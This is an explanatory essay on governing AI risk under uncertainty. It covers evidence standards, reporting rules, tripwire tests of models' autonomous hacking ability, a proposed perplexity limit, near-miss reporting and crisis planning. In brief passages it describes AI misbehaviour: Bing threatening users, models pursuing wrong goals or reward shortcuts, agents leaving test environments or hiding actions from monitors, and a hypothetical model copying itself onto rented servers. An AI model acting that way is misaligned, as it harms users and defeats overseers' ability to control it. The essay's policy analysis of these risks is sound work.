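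The group asked policymakers to focus on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. If a terrorist could find the same instructions in a library, an AI model that repeats them adds little risk. In the worked example, the 5% should therefore include only the extra chance of disaster due to AI.

In a 2024 paper, Bommasani and 16 colleagues said that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), published five months before the July article, criticised that paper and warned that a high bar of proof favours doing nothing.

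Their main reason is that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Researchers also find it easier to study harms they can measure in a laboratory, and many have worked for or taken money from the companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had industry ties that it did not disclose. The 2025 article lists such ties.

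Industries have benefited before from demanding more proof, though a financial interest does not make an argument wrong. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies both used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation, and Bommasani's group cited both cases in 2025 as failures that should not be repeated.

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these help governments learn.

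They list 15 such measures, including a register of frontier AI systems, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025, while the United States and Britain had each adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety. American states have since adopted some of the others, such as incident reports.

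These rules need legal force because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a faulty design could later help them lose a lawsuit. If every developer must document its risks, a careful developer is no longer at a disadvantage, and a court can compare its records with those of its rivals.

The two groups' underlying disagreement is about *s*, the chance of a usable warning. Suppose *s* is now 50% and the chance of disaster is 5%. Waiting then costs 50 − 39.5 × 0.5 = 30.25, much more than the 20 it costs to act now. If reporting rules that cost 1 raised *s* to 80%, waiting would cost 1 + 18.4 = 19.4, slightly less than acting. With a 1% chance of disaster, waiting is the right choice even without the rules, but they would cut its total cost from 6.05 to 4.68. So people who want to hold off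 on strict limits have an especially strong reason to support reporting rules.

This assumes that someone acts on the reports. A government that collects them and does nothing takes on the burden of the rules without raising *s*. Companies also fear that such rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers that stricter rules were needed, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Their answer is mostly fair, although officials can misread alarming reports.

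The two groups now nearly agree on what to do first. They still disagree about how strong the evidence for expensive limits must be.

### Can anyone put a number on the danger?

All these calculations require a probability of disaster, and some people doubt that anyone can supply one. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, "The whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful." They argued that nobody has past data to check such estimates against. They also hold that if reasonable people can reject a controversial belief, a government should not use it to justify restricting anyone's freedom.

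In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson answers that governments have long regulated risks they could not measure precisely, including climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He accepts that AI is more uncertain than any of these, but he thinks the rule about controversial beliefs would invalidate a large share of existing law.

Tokson also argues that people can estimate the risk by breaking it into parts, namely how likely it is that someone will build AI more capable than humans, that its goals will conflict with ours, and that it will then destroy us. There is some evidence on each part, such as the tasks at which AI already beats people and cases where AI systems have pursued the wrong goal.

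If the answers were, for illustration, 50%, 20% and 50%, multiplying them would give 5%. But if each answer is twice the true value, the true figure is about 0.6%, and if each is half the true value, it is 40%. In the worked example, the government should always wait at 0.6%, while at 40% it should act unless a usable warning is almost certain. Breaking up the problem makes the estimate easier to criticise, but not precise enough to settle the policy.

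Tokson puts more weight on a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similar outcome. But in the best-known survey, from 2023, that share ranged from about 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded. AI experts may also have no special skill at forecasting AI's effects on society. Even so, widespread concern among the people who know the technology best is a reason not to treat the chance as zero.

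Any decision to wait or act implies a judgement about the chance of disaster, even if nobody has estimated it. In the worked example, if the chance of a usable warning is 50%, waiting is right only when the chance of disaster is below about 2.5%, so a government that waits is acting as if it believed the chance was that low. If it thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average costs are the same as if the chance were 5%. Uncertainty about the probability is therefore not by itself a reason to wait, though it is a good reason to look for more information.

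For catastrophic risks, Tokson recommends *maximin*, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. In the worked example, the worst result of acting is a loss of 210 and the worst result of waiting is a loss of 1,000, so under maximin it is better to act. That would be true even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. Tokson avoids this problem by applying the rule only to risks that are more than trivial, but then somebody has to judge roughly how likely the disaster is, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such judgements.

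Maximin also helps little when both choices could end terribly. A senator who thinks that restricting American AI could let China win a war would reject 210 as the worst result of acting. The senator and supporters of restrictions would then have to argue about which catastrophe is more likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, so that a disaster does less damage, than rely on an estimate of its probability. Suppose better computer security costs $5 billion and would halve the damage from a $1 trillion cyberattack. If ordinary criminals already have a 2% chance of carrying out such an attack without AI, the security prevents an average loss of 0.02 × $500 billion = $10 billion, so it is worth buying even if AI adds no danger. Bommasani's group, which in 2025 included Narayanan, made the same argument for securing software.

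Resilience is the easiest of these policies to defend to someone who thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated. But it works best against harms that must pass through something people can protect, such as a bank's network or a laboratory that sells DNA. An AI system that could find its own way around such defences would be much harder to prepare for, and the case for restricting it in advance would still depend on how likely people thought such a system was.

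## What could trigger action before a disaster?

A government that waits for evidence can decide in advance what evidence would be enough. One way is to set a *tripwire*, a measurable condition that triggers a stated action. For example, a landlord might tell her engineer to shut off any heater whose carbon monoxide reading passes a set level, without asking her first. So far, most government tests of AI have produced results that nobody has to act on.

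### Tests of dangerous abilities

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. It estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete one of these tests, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

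AISI then built harder networks. On 1 December it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest one in every completed run. That network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never beat it.

GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a test network in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result shows what the model can do under those conditions, but it doesn't show that a member of the public could use it to break into a real company.

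Neither result automatically triggered any action. In April AISI advised organisations to keep up with basics such as security updates. In December the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, told them to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The agency wanted IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The advice is sensible, but organisations don't have to follow it.

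Some companies tie actions to test results. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached this level, so it tested its safeguards and security more heavily. The threshold did trigger action, but OpenAI set it, judged whether the model met it and decided what would follow.

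To make such promises firmer, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* proposes that companies and government agencies file plans with a public authority, stating what would make them act and what they would do. Mengesha suggests that they could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act.

### How a test can mislead

Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on the test. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra attack problems at four levels of difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" problems, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none at the top level, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra would therefore not have crossed a threshold set at the Elite level, even though it beat AISI's hardest network every time.

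A tripwire can also miss a capable model by chance. If the tripwire is set at one success in ten attempts, a model that completes the attack one time in ten would fail all ten attempts, and so go undetected, about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Testers also limit how much computing power a model may use, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit.

Tests also become less useful once every new model passes them, because they can no longer be used to tell which model is more dangerous. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected its hardest network to hold out "for a lot longer".

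A good test can still give a government time to act. In 2025 AISI found that models anyone can download were six to ten months behind the best ones at cyberattacks, and it has since found a smaller gap. A government may therefore have only a few months between the first worrying result and the release of a similar model that anyone can download and nobody can withdraw. Congress had passed no new AI law four and a half months after the Hugging Face break-in, so a legislature that starts drafting only after a worrying result will probably be too late.

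Events in 2026 loosely fit this pattern. In late September, cyberattacks had still not risen to match the record number of security fixes that software makers had issued since June (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The rise began about five months after AISI's April result. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap downloadable models, so the April test may not have measured the ability that mattered.

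### An agreed limit on capability

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that rival companies set common limits using a score called *perplexity* (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*).

A language model reads some text and gives a probability to each word fragment that might come next. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that really did come next. Perplexity follows from that:

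perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the right fragment a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

OpenAI measures its models' loss, or prediction error, on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) says that the loss was about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) with GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open problems in mathematics when it fell to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Under the plan proposed by Pachocki, the chief scientist, companies would not pass a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) says that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a similar proposal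 on 30 November, which would require safeguards before each step up.

The main advantage of a perplexity limit is that developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, before anyone has tested the model for dangerous abilities. They could stop at the limit instead of finding out afterwards that they had passed it.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that each company measures perplexity on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. Outside evaluators could solve this by testing every company's models on the same secret text. Kaplan's post discusses placing evaluators inside the companies, but neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks.

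Kaplan's other objection is harder to answer. He fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, and he warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained this way can learn to take shortcuts, as Google's did. Later training can also make a model more capable without changing its perplexity much. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own index of capability because of training after the stage that perplexity measures. A limit would therefore have to cover later training as well, probably by adding tests of what the finished model can do.

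Nobody knows at what perplexity AI becomes dangerous. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing to a common defence when they were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay. Rival AI companies may find it just as hard to agree on a threshold.

### Reporting near misses

An AI system might do something dangerous in real use long before it causes a disaster. Mines and airlines collect reports of such events, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system that does the same for AI.

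Reportable events could include an agent leaving its test environment, a model hiding its actions from the people monitoring it, and an officer catching a chatbot's false claim just before acting on it. Each report would describe what the system was doing, what access it had and what stopped the harm. Sidhu and colleagues also want companies to keep records of agents' actions, changes to their permissions and the decisions managers approved.

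Aviation's reporting system is a possible model for handling the reports and protecting the people who file them. An independent body with no power to punish could collect the reports, remove the names and warn other developers. The regulator could waive fines for honest mistakes that a company reports promptly, but not for crimes or concealment. Removing names would protect people less than it does in aviation, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that build frontier models. Engineers and companies would therefore also need legal protection.

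No such system exists, for several reasons. Official definitions differ on near misses, and the laws in force mostly leave them out. The evidence may be split between the developer, a cloud provider and the business using the model, and the logs may contain private conversations. Automatic monitors raise so many alerts that sorting them takes a lot of staff time. According to Mengesha and colleagues, even the reports that EU law requires go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

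Companies also have little reason to report incidents voluntarily, since a report might later help someone sue them. If they reported hundreds of trivial events and left out the serious ones, the system would look active, but people would learn little from it.

### Watching trends in harm

A government could also act on trends, provided that it separates harm from exposure. Mengesha and colleagues begin with a precise question: who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count, and over what period. They then compare exposure and harm per exposure in two periods, which gives four categories:

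| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | What a government might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or steady | Rising | Monitor more, investigate the causes urgently and perhaps regulate |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or steady | Keep watching in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or steady | Protect the people still affected and find out why it is getting worse for them |
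| Receding | Falling or steady | Falling | Continue whatever is working |

Chatbots' responses to talk of self-harm are classed as "mitigating", even though the total number of bad responses rose. The categories describe a harm's direction, not its size, so a large "mitigating" harm can deserve more attention than a small "escalating" one.

The method works poorly for deliberate attacks. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and victims rarely report failed attempts. A government can at least use an "unclassifiable" result to identify which data to collect. In a survey of 44 AI risk and safety specialists, 80% said they would use the method, which is good evidence that specialists want it but not that it is accurate.

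Trend monitoring also works only after harm has occurred in at least two periods that can be compared. It can help with scams or bad advice, but it cannot warn of a disaster that has no smaller version.

### Rules that produce evidence

All of these tools depend on information that companies may prefer to keep. The 15 measures that Casper and colleagues propose would make them collect it and hand it over:

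| Purpose | Measures |
|---|---|
| Give the government its own experts | A national AI institute |
| Make developers write things down | Registration of models; their intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; outside risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security; computing power; shutdown procedures |
| Let others check the documents | Access for regulators and, with secrets removed, the public; comparison with rivals' documents in court |
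| Bring problems to light | Labels on AI-made content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

The government can adopt these measures before it knows which danger is most likely. A description of shutdown procedures, for example, would be useful whether a model was helping a criminal or acting on its own.

Casper and colleagues consider the objections that such rules will lead to stricter ones and that 15 measures would be too much work. To the second, they reply that paperwork costs far less than limits on what a company may build, and that large developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. This reply is convincing for OpenAI or Google, but less so for a small company.

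A cut-off based on computing power or cost could exempt most small companies. Critics say that computing power is a poor guide to danger. Casper and colleagues agree that this matters for bans, but not for registration requirements, because the worst result of a mistake there is that a harmless company fills in some forms.

It is harder to stop a company from filling in the forms without revealing anything useful. Outside assessments and comparing companies' forms in court would help, but by February 2025 none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues reviewed had fully adopted either. Their review shows that governments could do more, but it does not measure whether such rules have reduced harm.

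### Preparing without a prediction

A flu pandemic topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as Covid-19 did. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to argue against preparing only for the likeliest crisis. They would have officials work out what a government must be able to do in many different crises:

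1. Planners write a varied set of scenarios. The researchers used four types of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each type they varied three features, such as whether anybody intended the harm.
2. They rate each government capability, such as cutting off a model's computing power, against every scenario. Would it help, could officials improvise it in time, and would the response fail without it?
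3. They choose what to prepare. One government might want whatever helps in the most scenarios, and another might want insurance against the very worst.

In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 crisis-response capabilities. They judged that a government would need to prepare all but one of the 13 before a crisis, and that 12 of the 13 were indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios. Coordination ranked high under nearly every method of choosing which capabilities to prioritize, which suggests that naming the agency that would lead in each type of crisis would be an inexpensive first step.

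These results are tentative because the team did the rating itself and gave each capability at most two ratings. A list of scenarios can also be lopsided. Terrorism was the subject of 12 of the 15 scenarios that the United States once used for national planning. The method does not determine when to act, so it needs to be combined with a tripwire or some other signal.

Some preparation requires changing the law. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Officials might find the copy quickly but have no legal power to make the cloud company shut it down. An emergency power would let them act the same day, as the FAA did when it grounded the Boeing 787. But officials might still hesitate to use the power, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, or they might use it too broadly and keep it too long.

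An expiry date limits that last danger. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 ended after two years. But expiry dates do not always work. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 surveillance powers to expire in 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Lawmakers who want an AI rule to end unless it proves useful should also require an independent review before the vote to renew it.

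### How early, and at what cost?

The tools differ in how soon they would act and in what a mistake would cost:

| Tool | When it would act | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that produce evidence | Before any warning | Low, mostly paperwork |
| Capability-based planning | Before any warning | Low, mostly staff time |
| Limit on perplexity | During training | Very high if it halts all stronger models |
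| Tests of dangerous abilities | After training, and ideally before release | Low if it leads to more tests, high if it blocks a model |
| Near-miss reports | After the first narrow escape | Low, unless officials overreact |
| Trend monitoring | After repeated harm | Moderate, usually an investigation |
| Emergency powers | Once a crisis begins | High, but an expiry date limits it |

The least demanding tools can be used now, but none of them stops a dangerous model. Tools that could do so will sometimes stop harmless models too, and if dangerous models are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. It will flag 18 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones, so about one alarm in six will be real.

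After a first alarm, a government could briefly delay the model and run a different test, blocking the model only if it fails both. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the number of harmless models blocked falls from 98 to about 10, but the number of dangerous models that get through rises from two to about four. Whether this is better than blocking after one failed test depends on how much harm one dangerous model could do.
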